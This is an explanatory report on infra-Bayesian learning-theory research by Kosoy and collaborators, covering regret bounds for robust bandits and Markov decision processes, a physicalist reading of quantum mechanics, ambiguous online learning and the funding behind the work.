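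Both papers are about how fast regret grows. A learner that loses 0.1 a round loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million. If regret instead grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the total loss is 100 times some constant after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 times that constant after a million. The size of the constant also matters. If it is 50, the learner loses 5,000 over the first 10,000 rounds, and its total loss is lower than that of the learner losing 0.1 a round only after 250,000 rounds.

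### A bandit with unknown credal sets

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. Learning theorists usually study two versions. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. Useful guarantees for adversarial bandits require either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary in some regular way between arms.

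Kosoy's version is in between. A hypothesis H gives each arm x a credal set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. After the agent picks an arm, "nature" can pick any distribution from that arm's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Nature stands for whatever the agent cannot predict and need not be a real opponent. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true.

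The guaranteed value of an arm is the lowest expected reward over the distributions in its credal set. Over N rounds,

regret = N × (guaranteed value of the best arm under H) − (the agent's expected total reward when nature does its worst within H).

Kosoy illustrates this with traffic lights. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average numbers of leisure trips and of trips on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change from day to day for any reason, including the weather and the lights themselves.

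Suppose each cycle of the lights lasts 60 seconds. An average of 1,000 people a day drive to the beach or the cinema, and 500 take the third road through both junctions. If a light is red for r seconds in each cycle, a driver meets a red light with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/120 seconds. If every light is red for 30 seconds in each cycle, the expected total wait is 15,000 seconds a day, regardless of how many of the 1,000 drivers go to the beach and how many go to the cinema.

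The city could instead make the light red for 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road. The total would then be about 11,700 seconds if everyone went to the beach, but 21,700 if everyone went to the cinema. The equal setting has the lowest worst-case total. If the third road also carried 1,000 trips, the lowest worst-case total would come from 40 seconds of red for the leisure drivers and 20 for everyone else. The agent therefore has to learn the two averages, and its regret is how much worse it does than someone who knew them but could not predict the split.

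This standard is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. If everyone happened to go to the beach all year, a shorter red light there would have been better, but Kosoy's definition does not count the missed opportunity as regret. She accepts this because the stronger standard often cannot be met in games against an opponent.

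### Which hypotheses the theorem covers

Kosoy's theorem applies to credal sets that linear equations define. Each set contains every distribution whose average outcome satisfies the equations for that arm. "Beach and cinema trips add up to 1,000 on average" is one such equation. A vector θ with Z coordinates represents each hypothesis, and the equations for arm x have the form

F(x, θ, average outcome) = 0,

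where F is linear in θ and in the outcome. F can depend on the arm in any continuous way. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly as the outcome changes.

If the agent sees only its reward, these conditions exclude even simple hypotheses, such as that an arm's average reward is between 0.4 and 0.7. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses stated as inequalities often have poor regret bounds. She doesn't give the argument, but an example suggests why.

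Suppose each arm and each hypothesis is a direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each hypothesis sets a minimum for each arm's average reward, equal to the cosine of the angle between the arm and the hypothesis. The arm that points the same way as the true hypothesis therefore has an average reward of at least 1. If the agent tries another arm and receives 0.5, it can rule out only the hypotheses within 60 degrees of that arm, which make up less than a millionth of the total. The agent could therefore receive 0.5 from more than a million arms before it finds the right one. If the hypotheses gave exact averages instead of minimums, 100 well-chosen arms would be enough to identify the true hypothesis.

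### The algorithm

Kosoy calls her algorithm IUCB, for "imprecise UCB", after a standard family of bandit algorithms that use upper confidence bounds. It works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis as a candidate.
2. Find the candidate whose best arm has the highest guaranteed value.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and keep the average of the outcomes. After each pull, measure how far each candidate is from the nearest vector that fits the average exactly. Stop after τ pulls, when the largest of these distances is at least 2(Z + 1)η/√τ.
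4. Discard every candidate whose distance is more than η/√τ, then return to step 2.

A larger η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis because of an unlucky run, but also makes it wait longer before discarding anything. The allowance shrinks as 1/√τ because the random error in an average does too. With Z = 2, the agent waits to discard hypotheses until the largest distance is at least six times the allowance, so each round of discarding leaves at most a sixth of that distance.

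Like the haggling agents, IUCB is optimistic in choosing between hypotheses and pessimistic about whatever the chosen hypothesis leaves unspecified. If the arm it pulls keeps yielding the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, the agent loses nothing by pulling that arm forever, even if the hypothesis is false. If the arm yields less, the average outcome stops fitting the hypothesis, which the agent eventually discards.

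The proof limits how often this can happen. Each round of discarding removes a fixed fraction of the candidate set's volume. After enough rounds, the set is so thin in one direction that differences in that direction hardly affect the reward. The same argument then applies in one dimension fewer, and the dimension can drop at most Z times.

### The regret bound

With a suitable η, Kosoy proves that the expected regret of IUCB over N rounds is at most about

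(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N + Z² × C,

leaving out constant factors and logarithms. Z is the number of coordinates in a hypothesis, W is the number of equations for each arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The number of arms does not appear, so there can be infinitely many.

R and S have no counterpart in the ordinary theory of bandits. R behaves like the *condition number* of a system of equations. It is large when some changes to a hypothesis affect its equations much more than other changes of the same size.

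S is the sine of an angle. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis allows only those on one line. If the line passes through the centre, it meets the edge of the disc at a right angle and S is 1. If the line only touches the edge, the hypothesis allows a single outcome and S is 0. An average outcome 0.1 further round the edge is then only 0.005 from the line, so the data seem to fit the hypothesis closely. But the average is 20 times as far from the single allowed outcome, and the agent's reward may be correspondingly lower than it expected.

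Kosoy also works out R and S for some natural types of hypothesis. S is 1 if a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or of one event given another, and at least 0.1 if it fixes the probabilities of ten logically independent events. R is at most 2 if the hypothesis gives the exact average outcome for each arm. Her thesis proves that a regret bound of this kind generally needs both R and S, since in some examples regret grows too fast for any such bound that omits one of them.

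Another of Kosoy's examples shows how large the bound can be. Each month a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies have shown how the doses affect the first symptom, and how the third depends on the doses and the other two symptoms, apart from five numbers that differ between patients. Nobody can predict the second symptom. She calculates that Z = 10, W = 5, S = 1 and R is at most 12.

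With R = 12, the main term is 12 × 10² × 5^(5/6) × √N, or about 4,600 × √N. If the reward is between 0 and 1 each month, nobody can lose more than N in N months. The main term stays above N for about 21 million months, or 1.75 million years, and the missing constants could make this longer. The algorithm might do far better in practice, because the bound describes the worst case the proof cannot exclude. But for this patient, the theorem guarantees only that the average loss would eventually become small.

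The bound is also looser than necessary for ordinary linear bandits, the simplest case. With Z coordinates, it grows as Z² × √N, while other researchers had already proved a bound that grows as Z × √N. Kosoy listed closing this gap as a problem for future work.

### Reward now against information for later

IUCB depends on the equations. Appel and Kosoy wanted a theory that could measure how hard it is to learn any class of credal-set hypotheses. They started from the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced for hypotheses that are single distributions.

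It can be worth losing reward in a round if the agent learns something in return. Suppose a machine has 100 numbered buttons, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. Another button, the lamp, gives no reward but displays the number of the rewarding button. An agent with no information loses 1 by pressing the lamp, slightly more than the 0.99 it loses on average by pressing a numbered button at random, but after pressing the lamp it knows the right button and never loses anything again. Without the lamp, finding that button would take about 50 presses on average.

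The coefficient measures information by the *squared Hellinger distance* between the agent's current prediction and a hypothesis's prediction. This is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. Before the agent has learned anything, it expects the lamp to display each number with probability 1/100, while each hypothesis predicts one number with certainty, so the squared distance is 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. For a random numbered button, the average squared distance is about 0.014.

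For a given way of choosing actions, the agent's cost under a hypothesis is

(expected regret if the hypothesis is true) − γ × (expected squared distance between the agent's prediction and the hypothesis),

where γ is a price that converts information into reward. With γ = 2, the lamp costs 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and a random numbered button costs about 0.96. The decision-estimation coefficient is the cost under the worst hypothesis when the agent chooses its actions as well as it can. A low coefficient means that in every round the agent either loses little or learns a lot. A good predictor can only be badly wrong a limited number of times, so the total loss is limited too.

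Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, used a version of the coefficient that does not subtract a term for information gained. It considers only hypotheses whose expected squared distance from the agent's prediction is at most a small number, ε². The agent's actions would hardly distinguish these hypotheses from its prediction, so experience would not correct a bad choice, and the agent needs low regret under all of them. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret nearly match.

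### Adapting the coefficient to credal sets

Appel and Kosoy first had to change how they measured the distance between a prediction and a hypothesis. Suppose the agent predicts that an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and under the hypothesis the probability of that reward is between 0.4 and 0.7. The hypothesis allows this prediction, so no amount of data that fits the prediction can refute the hypothesis, and the distance should be zero. If the agent predicts a probability of 0.8, the distance is measured to the nearest allowed value, 0.7. When the prediction is itself a set of distributions, they measure from the member of that set that is furthest from the hypothesis.

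The regret also needs a different definition. A hypothesis gives only the worst expected reward for each action, but the agent may well earn more. Appel and Kosoy therefore compare the best guaranteed reward under the hypothesis with the reward the agent predicts for its actions. A separate part of the proof ensures that this prediction isn't too high.

Finally, the sharp cut-off at ε² did not work for credal sets, because the agent had no guarantee against hypotheses just outside it. Appel and Kosoy replaced it with the *fuzzy* coefficient. Nature assigns the hypotheses weights totaling at most 1, and the weighted average of their squared distances must be at most ε². A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of 0.5, so half of its regret still counts. The fuzzy coefficient is the highest weighted regret that nature can achieve when the agent chooses the best action probabilities.

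The agent then repeats a loop called *Estimations to Decisions*. An estimator predicts the outcome of each action. The agent finds the action probabilities that minimise the fuzzy coefficient for this prediction, and picks an action at random with those probabilities. After seeing the outcome, it drops every hypothesis whose total distance from past predictions has become too large to be due to chance.

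### An estimator that works like a prediction market

When hypotheses are credal sets instead of single distributions, an estimator can predict accurately and still keep overestimating the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8. An estimator that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but an agent relying on it would receive less than predicted every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore need to limit both the estimator's inaccuracy and its optimism.

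Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an account that bets against the market's current prediction whenever the prediction conflicts with the hypothesis. Another account bets that the reward will be lower than the market predicts. Each round, the estimator sets its prediction so that the total money stays the same whatever happens. An account that made money reliably would end up with more than the total, which is impossible. So the market's prediction can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long, or keep overestimating the reward.

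The total inaccuracy is at most ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of hypotheses and δ is the probability that the limit fails. With δ = 0.01, this is about 12 for 1,000 hypotheses and about 19 for a million, so the limit rises slowly as hypotheses are added. The total optimism grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of representative hypotheses and widen their credal sets slightly, so that every hypothesis fits inside one of the widened sets.

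### Where the upper and lower bounds fail to meet

Over T rounds, the regret of Estimations to Decisions is at most

2T × (fuzzy coefficient at ε) + (total optimism) + 2Tδ, with ε = √(total inaccuracy / T).

As T grows, ε shrinks, so the regret depends on how quickly the fuzzy coefficient shrinks with ε. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the first term grows with √T.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can achieve. The table compares the two bounds for three rates, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the estimation term.

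| Fuzzy coefficient proportional to | Upper bound | Lower bound | Regret at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The theorem gives none | At most 100 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | Between 100 and 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | Between 1,000 and about 2,150 |

In the middle row, the theory leaves open whether the best possible algorithm loses only a tenth of what the upper bound allows. The corresponding upper and lower bounds of Foster, Golowich and Han for single distributions are much closer together.

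The bounds are still good enough to show whether a class of hypotheses is learnable. Appel and Kosoy call a class *learnable* if some algorithm has regret that grows no faster than T^p, for some p below 1. A class is learnable if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class is not learnable. A researcher can therefore often find out whether a new class is learnable by studying this coefficient, without first inventing an algorithm for the class.

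### Linear bandits again, and tables of states

Appel and Kosoy applied their theory to Kosoy's linear bandits and reduced the bound's dependence on the number of coordinates, Z, from Z² to Z, which matches the rate for ordinary linear bandits. The new bound also scales with √W instead of the W^(5/6) in Kosoy's journal paper.

For the patient with three symptoms, if the doses come in fixed steps, the main term falls from about 4,600 × √N to about 270 × √N. It then drops below N after 72,000 months, or 6,000 years, which is about 290 times sooner than before but still too late to help the patient.

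Their other application is to *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its reward and next state. In a robust one, each state and action has a credal set from which nature picks those probabilities. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. It can describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people it meets only by a set of possible behaviours.

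The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with n states and k actions, and starts again from the same place after each episode. Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as a single decision, in which the agent chooses a complete policy and then observes everything that happens. They assume roughly that the total reward for an episode is at most 1, and prove a regret of about

H × √(n³ × k × T).

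The proof uses the fact that the agent needs only a partial description of the world. For each state and step, it needs one recommended action and a minimum for how well that action turns out, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Hypotheses of this kind don't describe the other actions. Every robust decision process in the class has such a simplified substitute, and an agent with low regret under the substitute also has low regret under the original.

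The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues in 2021, grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. But it depends less on the number of states, so the new bound is better only when there are many episodes. After adjusting for the two papers' different limits on reward, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds n⁷ × k. That is about 4,400 episodes with three states and two actions, and 40 million with ten states and four actions.

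### How this differs from earlier work on robust learning

Many earlier guarantees for learners with false hypotheses allow an extra loss in every round, in proportion to how far the true world is from the nearest hypothesis. An extra loss of 0.1 per round adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, and more experience does not lower the loss per round. Most of these results also require a hypothesis that is approximately right in every situation. With credal sets, the permanent extra loss disappears if one of the hypotheses is true.

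Most work on robust Markov decision processes is meant for agents that are trained in a simulator and must then cope with a real world that differs slightly from it. The credal sets in this work are usually balls of a fixed size around the simulator's probabilities. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns directly from the world, and its credal sets can have any convex shape.

Tian and colleagues did the closest earlier work, although they studied two-player games and did not present it as a theory of incomplete hypotheses. They also found robust decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This is a strong reason for Appel and Kosoy to compare the agent with the best guaranteed reward instead.

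Despite that choice, the agent can still earn more than worst-case rewards when conditions are favourable. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because a vague one and a more specific one may both allow what happens. An agent with low regret under all of them earns on average nearly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. For instance, if leisure drivers follow a regular pattern and one of the hypotheses describes it, the agent will learn to exploit it.

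### What the guarantees leave out

Neither paper gives an algorithm that is known to run fast. The robust decision process with ten states, four actions and ten steps has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies, and in each episode the agent has to find the best probabilities for choosing among them. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows with √T in this setting. They cite a fast algorithm that does so when the agent can see its opponent's actions, but an agent usually cannot see which distribution nature picked.

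Kosoy is more optimistic about linear bandits. In a later review of her forum post *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), she wrote that there was still no efficient algorithm for the robust version, "(probably) just because nobody got around to solving it". The ordinary version has efficient algorithms, so she may be right, but this is a guess until somebody finds one for the robust version.

The theorems also give no useful guarantee against traps. The bandit has no lasting state, and the robust decision process restarts after every episode. If one button could break a machine permanently, every action would earn nothing afterwards. A true hypothesis has to allow for whatever happens after any sequence of actions, so it could not guarantee more than zero for any button. The theorem would still hold, but the agent would have no regret even if it broke the machine on the first day.

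The bounds are also weak for large hypothesis classes. With a million coordinates, a bound proportional to Z × √T stays above T until T reaches 10¹². The bound for decision processes grows with the number of states, which is enormous for any detailed description of the real world. Kosoy suggests looking for bounds that depend on a subtler measure of complexity than the number of coordinates. She also suggests extending her linear theory from bandits to problems with states.

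Both papers also use only credal sets, without the extra numbers that the full theory attaches to their members. Kosoy called her linear result a "toy-model test" of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs impossible amounts of data. In the linear case it does not, and the later paper gives researchers a way to run the same test on many other classes. Kosoy left open whether linear methods, or methods derived from them, will have any part in the final theory.

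### Who paid for the papers

Kosoy lists ALTER and the Technion as her affiliations in the journal paper, but the funders she names are MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Hebrew University, which gave her a scholarship. The Effective Ventures money was probably her grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then part of that organisation. She thanks her adviser, the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, for stressing the need for examples. So ALTER's part in this paper seems to have been small. She had finished the thesis by May 2024, the year she joined ALTER's staff.

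ALTER's part in the COLT paper is clearer. Appel gives CORAL as his affiliation, and the funders include ARIA, whose contract ALTER helped carry out. The paper also acknowledges MIRI, Effective Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation. Appel and Kosoy cite the earlier bandit work and improve on it, but self-citation is weak evidence of wider influence. It is too soon after publication for citation counts to mean much.

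## Checking the results: physicalism, ambiguous prediction and unfinished work

Like standard learning theory, Appel and Kosoy's regret theorems keep the agent separate from the world it acts on, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism does not. In early 2024 Gergely Szucs, then working for ALTER's sister project in the United States, applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Szucs, 2024) sets up a small quantum universe and works out which copies of an agent exist in it.

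This is relevant to alignment. Suppose an AI cares about a person's welfare and thinks of the world as made of ordinary objects. Once it learns quantum mechanics, its best description of the world is a wavefunction, which doesn't specify where the people are. The AI needs a way to carry its values over to the new description. Kosoy proposes stating both beliefs and values in terms of computations, which can stay the same when the AI's physical theory changes. The theory then has to determine which computations the universe runs.

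### Which computations a quantum universe runs

This is easy in everyday cases. If someone has calculated the 700th digit of pi, the universe contains the result. Quantum mechanics makes the question harder because it doesn't supply a complete list of facts to check. The *Born rule* gives the probabilities for the results of any one measurement, but the theory gives no joint probabilities for measurements that exclude each other, such as those of a particle's exact position and momentum.

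Kosoy argues in a review of Szucs's post that the best-known interpretations of quantum mechanics don't solve the problem. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to a definite result at each observation. This predicts what an agent will see, but doesn't help an agent that cares about things it will never see. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in some branch of the world, and Kosoy finds no proper rule for what an agent should expect to observe. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation gives particles definite paths, but it fits badly with relativity and works only if an agent's observations depend on positions alone.

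Szucs builds his alternative in these steps:

1. Model the agent as a policy, which fixes an action for every series of observations, and a memory tape that records what the agent sees and does.
2. Treat the tape and the environment as one quantum system that never collapses.
3. For each policy, use the Born rule to find the probabilities for every possible measurement of the whole system.
4. Form the set of all joint distributions that agree with these probabilities. This leaves the correlations between different measurements completely open.
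5. Put no probabilities on the policies. The agent treats its own policy as a mathematical fact that it doesn't know yet.
6. Apply the *bridge transform*, the central operation of physicalism. It turns a belief about policies and physics into a belief about which of the policy's outputs the universe contains.

If the universe contains the policy's output for a particular series of observations, a copy of the agent that made those observations exists. Roughly, the bridge transform tests this by changing the output. If the physical world could look the same whatever the output was, the universe need not contain that computation.

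### One quantum coin

Szucs's smallest example amounts to a quantum coin with equal chances of heads and tails, and an agent that can press left or right after seeing it. Suppose the agent's policy is to always press left. To find out whether a copy that saw heads exists, we can compare this policy with one that presses right after heads and left after tails. If there were no such copy, nothing in the world would reveal which of the two policies the agent had.

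Someone who only reads the memory tape finds the same record under both policies whenever the coin lands tails, which is half the time. On this evidence, the probability that no copy saw heads could be as high as 0.5, the same as the Copenhagen probability of not seeing heads. But other measurements of the whole system separate the policies better. In one that Szucs gives, a result has probability 2/3 under one policy and never occurs under the other, so the two distributions share only 1/3 of their probability. The best measurement lowers this overlap to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

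The two theories therefore differ about a single coin. Szucs also shows that a copy that saw heads and a copy that saw tails can coexist, so he regards the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation.

For events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, the theories almost agree. If an event has Copenhagen probability p, the highest physicalist probability that no copy of the agent experiences it is between

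1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) and 1 − p.

This is between 0.00005 and 0.01 for p = 0.99, and between about 0.986 and 0.9999 for p = 0.0001. According to Kosoy, under normal conditions, where separate branches don't interfere with each other, any statistical test that a copy runs will confirm the usual quantum probabilities in the long run.

These are all upper limits on the probability that a copy is missing. The upper limit on the probability that a copy exists is always 1, because a more detailed description of the physics might always contain it. Szucs also found that a copy partway through a series of observations can be more certain to exist than any of its continuations. He suggests loosely reading this as branches of the world "disappearing".

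### What the agent would choose

Suppose heads gives the agent a loss of 1 and tails a loss of 0. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the expected loss is 0.5. The physicalist agent's worst-case expected loss is only about 0.13, the highest probability that no copy saw tails. If both copies exist, only the better outcome counts toward the loss.

This follows from physicalism's *monotonicity principle*, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. Szucs lists the principle among the framework's limitations and calls it "not immediately intuitive". The limitation is serious for a theory of human values, since most people would think it bad to create another copy of someone who suffers. A forum post from April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, considers a version without the principle, and Kosoy wrote that somebody still has to recheck Szucs's result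 for that version.

The difference in losses matters less over a long period. Szucs proves that if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the lowest average loss is nearly the same under both theories. A policy that is nearly optimal under one is also nearly optimal under the other. If the first observation fixes the loss forever, the theories assign different values to the agent's prospects, but the same long-run behaviour is still best under both.

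They can recommend different behaviour in *Wigner's friend*, a thought experiment in which a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, friend included. If the friend takes the same action whatever she sees, quantum mechanics without collapse predicts Wigner's result with certainty, but a friend who thinks her own measurement caused a collapse considers two results equally likely. Szucs gives the friend a penalty that depends only on Wigner's result. Her best policy therefore depends on whether she assumes a collapse, and the physicalist agent chooses the policy that is best if there is no collapse.

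### Objections to the quantum result

One reader asked how probability distributions could represent interference, in which quantum possibilities cancel each other out. Kosoy replied that no theorem rules this out. Bell's theorem excludes only hidden facts that are *local*, meaning that each has a location and can't influence others faster than light. The theorem also assumes ordinary probabilities and a single world, while Szucs's model uses sets of distributions and allows several worlds. Kosoy didn't know whether the model was local.

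Another reader defended the Copenhagen interpretation, arguing that Wigner and his friend disagree about when the collapse happened but not about anything either of them measures, so a physicist who only wants predictions faces no contradiction. That seems right, but it doesn't address Kosoy's complaint, which is about agents that care about more than their own observations.

The same reader doubted that information could be all there is, because the same information can take different physical forms. He thought a theory based only on information would explain consciousness no better than materialism does. Szucs's theorems cannot resolve this objection. If there is more to a mind than its computations, an AI whose values are stated only in terms of computations might miss something important.

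Another suggestion was to choose a set of possible histories of the universe and minimise the expected loss over them. The reply was that the answer would depend on which histories were chosen, and that physicalism is meant to express losses in a way that carries over from one description of the world to another.

Kosoy considers the work "a milestone result", and says she wasn't sure it would succeed until Szucs had figured out the details. She supplied several of the core ideas, so her opinion is not independent, and Szucs notes that he isn't an expert on interpretations of quantum mechanics. His model also divides the universe into an agent and an environment, which physicalism was supposed to avoid. He expects a fuller version to include a "theory of origin" that explains how the agent arises within the universe, but he has only an informal sketch of it. So far, he has tested physicalism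 only in a small model, where he showed that it is compatible with ordinary quantum predictions.

### Predicting several labels at once

Kosoy's next paper on incomplete knowledge leaves out physics, rewards and probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that sees a situation, names one or more labels that might come next, and then sees the actual label. An unknown true hypothesis permits certain labels in each situation. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and contains only labels that the true hypothesis permits:

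actual label ∈ prediction ⊆ permitted labels.

For example, suppose a car at a junction can turn left, go straight or turn right, and the true hypothesis is that drivers there never turn right. If the car turns left, both "left" and "left or straight" are correct predictions. "Straight" is an *overconfidence mistake*, because it excludes what happened. "Left, straight or right" is an *underconfidence mistake*, because it includes a move that the true hypothesis rules out, so a learner can't succeed by always naming every move.

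The learner detects an overconfidence mistake immediately, but it may never detect underconfidence. For example, if no car turns right, drivers may be unable to, or none may have wanted to yet. Because some permitted labels might never occur, Kosoy doesn't require the learner to name them all.

In classical online learning, where each situation has one correct label, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning adds one further possibility, growth with √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Every class of hypotheses with a finite number of labels has one of these three rates. The junctions can illustrate all of them:

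| What the learner knows at the start | Growth of the best guarantee | Mistakes in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One move never happens at any junction, but it could be any of the three | Constant | At most 2 |
| Right turns never happen at one junction out of an endless number, and every other move is possible everywhere | √N | Between 100 and 200 |
| Any combination of moves might be possible at each junction, and every junction is new | N | 10,000 |

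The first row follows from Kosoy's result that the best mistake bound for a finite class is at most the number of hypotheses minus one.

In the second row, the learner can name all three moves on its first 100 visits to each junction. If it has seen no right turn there by then, it stops naming "right" until it sees one. It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all at the special junction, and at most one overconfidence mistake at any other junction, only after 100 visits. At most 100 junctions can get 100 visits in 10,000 rounds, so the learner makes at most 200 mistakes in total. Under Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes.

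In the third row, the learner fails every time. If it leaves out a move, that move may happen, and if it names all three, the true hypothesis may permit only one.

### How the learner weighs its hypotheses

One of Kosoy's algorithms achieves the best possible guarantee exactly but must compute the worst case over possible continuations, which would probably take far too long for most practical problems. Her *Weighted Aggregation Algorithm* is simpler. It drops every hypothesis that experience refutes, and multiplies the weight of a remaining hypothesis by a fixed number above 1 whenever the learner's prediction would be underconfident if that hypothesis were true. The learner names a label only if the hypotheses that permit it hold a large enough share of the total weight.

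Suppose there are 101 junctions, each initially equally likely to be the one without right turns, and the multiplier is 1.1. Kosoy's formula then requires the hypotheses that permit a right turn to hold 11/12 of the total weight, or about 92%, for the learner to name "right". At any one junction, 100 hypotheses permit a right turn and one doesn't. Each time the learner names "right" there and the car does something else, the weight of the one that doesn't grows by 10%. After 24 such visits, that weight has grown from 1 to 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8, while the others still total 100. Their share is then 100/109.8, or about 91%, so the learner stops naming "right" on the 25th visit.

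The √N rate had already appeared in *apple tasting*, an older problem in learning theory. Someone sorting apples learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so they never find out whether throwing one away untasted was a mistake. Naming a doubtful label can hide a mistake in the same way. Kosoy proves that for every apple-tasting problem there is an ambiguous learning problem with exactly the same best guarantee.

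The theory assumes that one hypothesis is completely true, so a single unexpected right turn would make either algorithm discard the true hypothesis for good. Kosoy's early attempts to relax this assumption suggest the classical methods don't work in that case. She also leaves open what happens with infinitely many labels, or with hypotheses that permit sets of probability distributions, as in infra-Bayesianism.

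### Compositional learning theory

Kosoy described the paper as her first rigorous attempt at *compositional learning theory*, in which a learner could build its model of the world one part at a time. This requires a precise notion of a partly finished model. Infra-Bayesianism provides one, but what the agent does about the missing parts depends heavily on its reward, whereas ambiguous predictions don't involve a reward.

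Kosoy hopes that the finished theory will explain how learners can need exponentially less data and computing time when the world's regularities are made of parts. It might explain why deep learning works so well, or lead to competitive methods with strong guarantees. The public results are much more modest. In March 2023 she posted *Compositional language for hypotheses about computations*, and she later wrote the string machine paper with Cataltepe. When she announced *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she mentioned unpublished results showing that its measure of difficulty behaves well when some classes of hypotheses are split into parts. But her attempts to get fast algorithms from it "haven't produced much so far", and she was more optimistic about other approaches.

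A reader of the announcement asked why anyone trying to solve alignment should care about the paper. Kosoy answered that without a guarantee about how an AI generalises to new cases, nobody can be sure it will infer the right goal from its training. Her definition of a person's values would probably also depend on similar guarantees, since a person's values would be roughly the goals they pursue with a particular kind of guaranteed success. This is a coherent reason to study learning theory, but many steps remain between a bound on mistakes and a safe AI.

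### Agents that reason about their own reasoning

Kosoy's work on *metacognitive agents* would extend the theory of learning from reward to agents that reason about their own thinking. Such an agent might have to decide whether to carry out a long calculation when it is uncertain of the result. She expects the theory to cover symbolic reasoning and traps, and to give a formal account of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Covering traps would be valuable because her published regret bounds give no useful protection against them. None of the posts on Kosoy's list up to June 2025 is devoted to metacognitive agents, though the prize topic about an agent with its own computer seems closely related.

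### Several agents and ambidistributions

Kosoy's multi-agent work aims to avoid the grain-of-truth problem and determine how rational agents should act when they can reason about one another. The haggling post is its clearest public result. In mid-2025, Kosoy was also working on *ambidistributions* with Jean-Marie Droz. Their name suggests they are related to the infradistributions in the full infra-Bayesian theory. Her funding request doesn't list them among CORAL's main areas, so they may have been a side project or part of the multi-agent work.

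### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy previously called PreDCA, is her proposal for getting an AI to learn and act on its user's values. She calls it a "candidate approach" to an alignment protocol. She described it in her 2023 overview of the agenda but didn't claim to have proved that it works.

The protocol depends on several of the unfinished theories. It uses physicalism, so it needs a satisfactory account of which computations the universe runs. The monotonicity principle would also be a poor basis for representing many people's values. In addition, the protocol needs learning guarantees that hold for agents with limited computing power. An engineer could not build the protocol from what Kosoy had published by mid-2025, and nobody could yet prove the kind of theorem about it that motivates the agenda.

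In mid-2026, ALTER wrote that Kosoy's team had continued to make progress. It named no specific result but referred readers to a research update from the end of 2025.

### Research output from 2022 to mid-2025

The table leaves out exercises, lectures and other teaching material. By the summer of 2025, two of the ten items had passed academic review. ALTER or its sister project clearly employed an author of each of three items: Szucs's post on quantum mechanics, Appel and Kosoy's paper, and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Kosoy's earlier work is harder to assign, because MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists her as both a MIRI research associate and a member of ALTER's board.

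| Result | Authors | Date | Form | Employer or support at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum logic | Szucs | February 2023 | Post | MATS scholar |
| Compositional language for hypotheses | Kosoy | March 2023 | Post | MIRI research associate |
| Population games | Malyasova | March 2023 | Post | Possibly a MATS scholar |
| Overview of the agenda | Kosoy | April 2023 | Post | MIRI research associate |
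| Quantum mechanics in physicalism | Szucs | Early 2024 | Post | ALTER's US sister project |
| Infra-Bayesian haggling | A MATS scholar, from Kosoy's draft | May 2024 | Post | MATS scholar |
| String machines | Cataltepe and Kosoy | 2024 | Preprint and post | BERI grant for Cataltepe's project |
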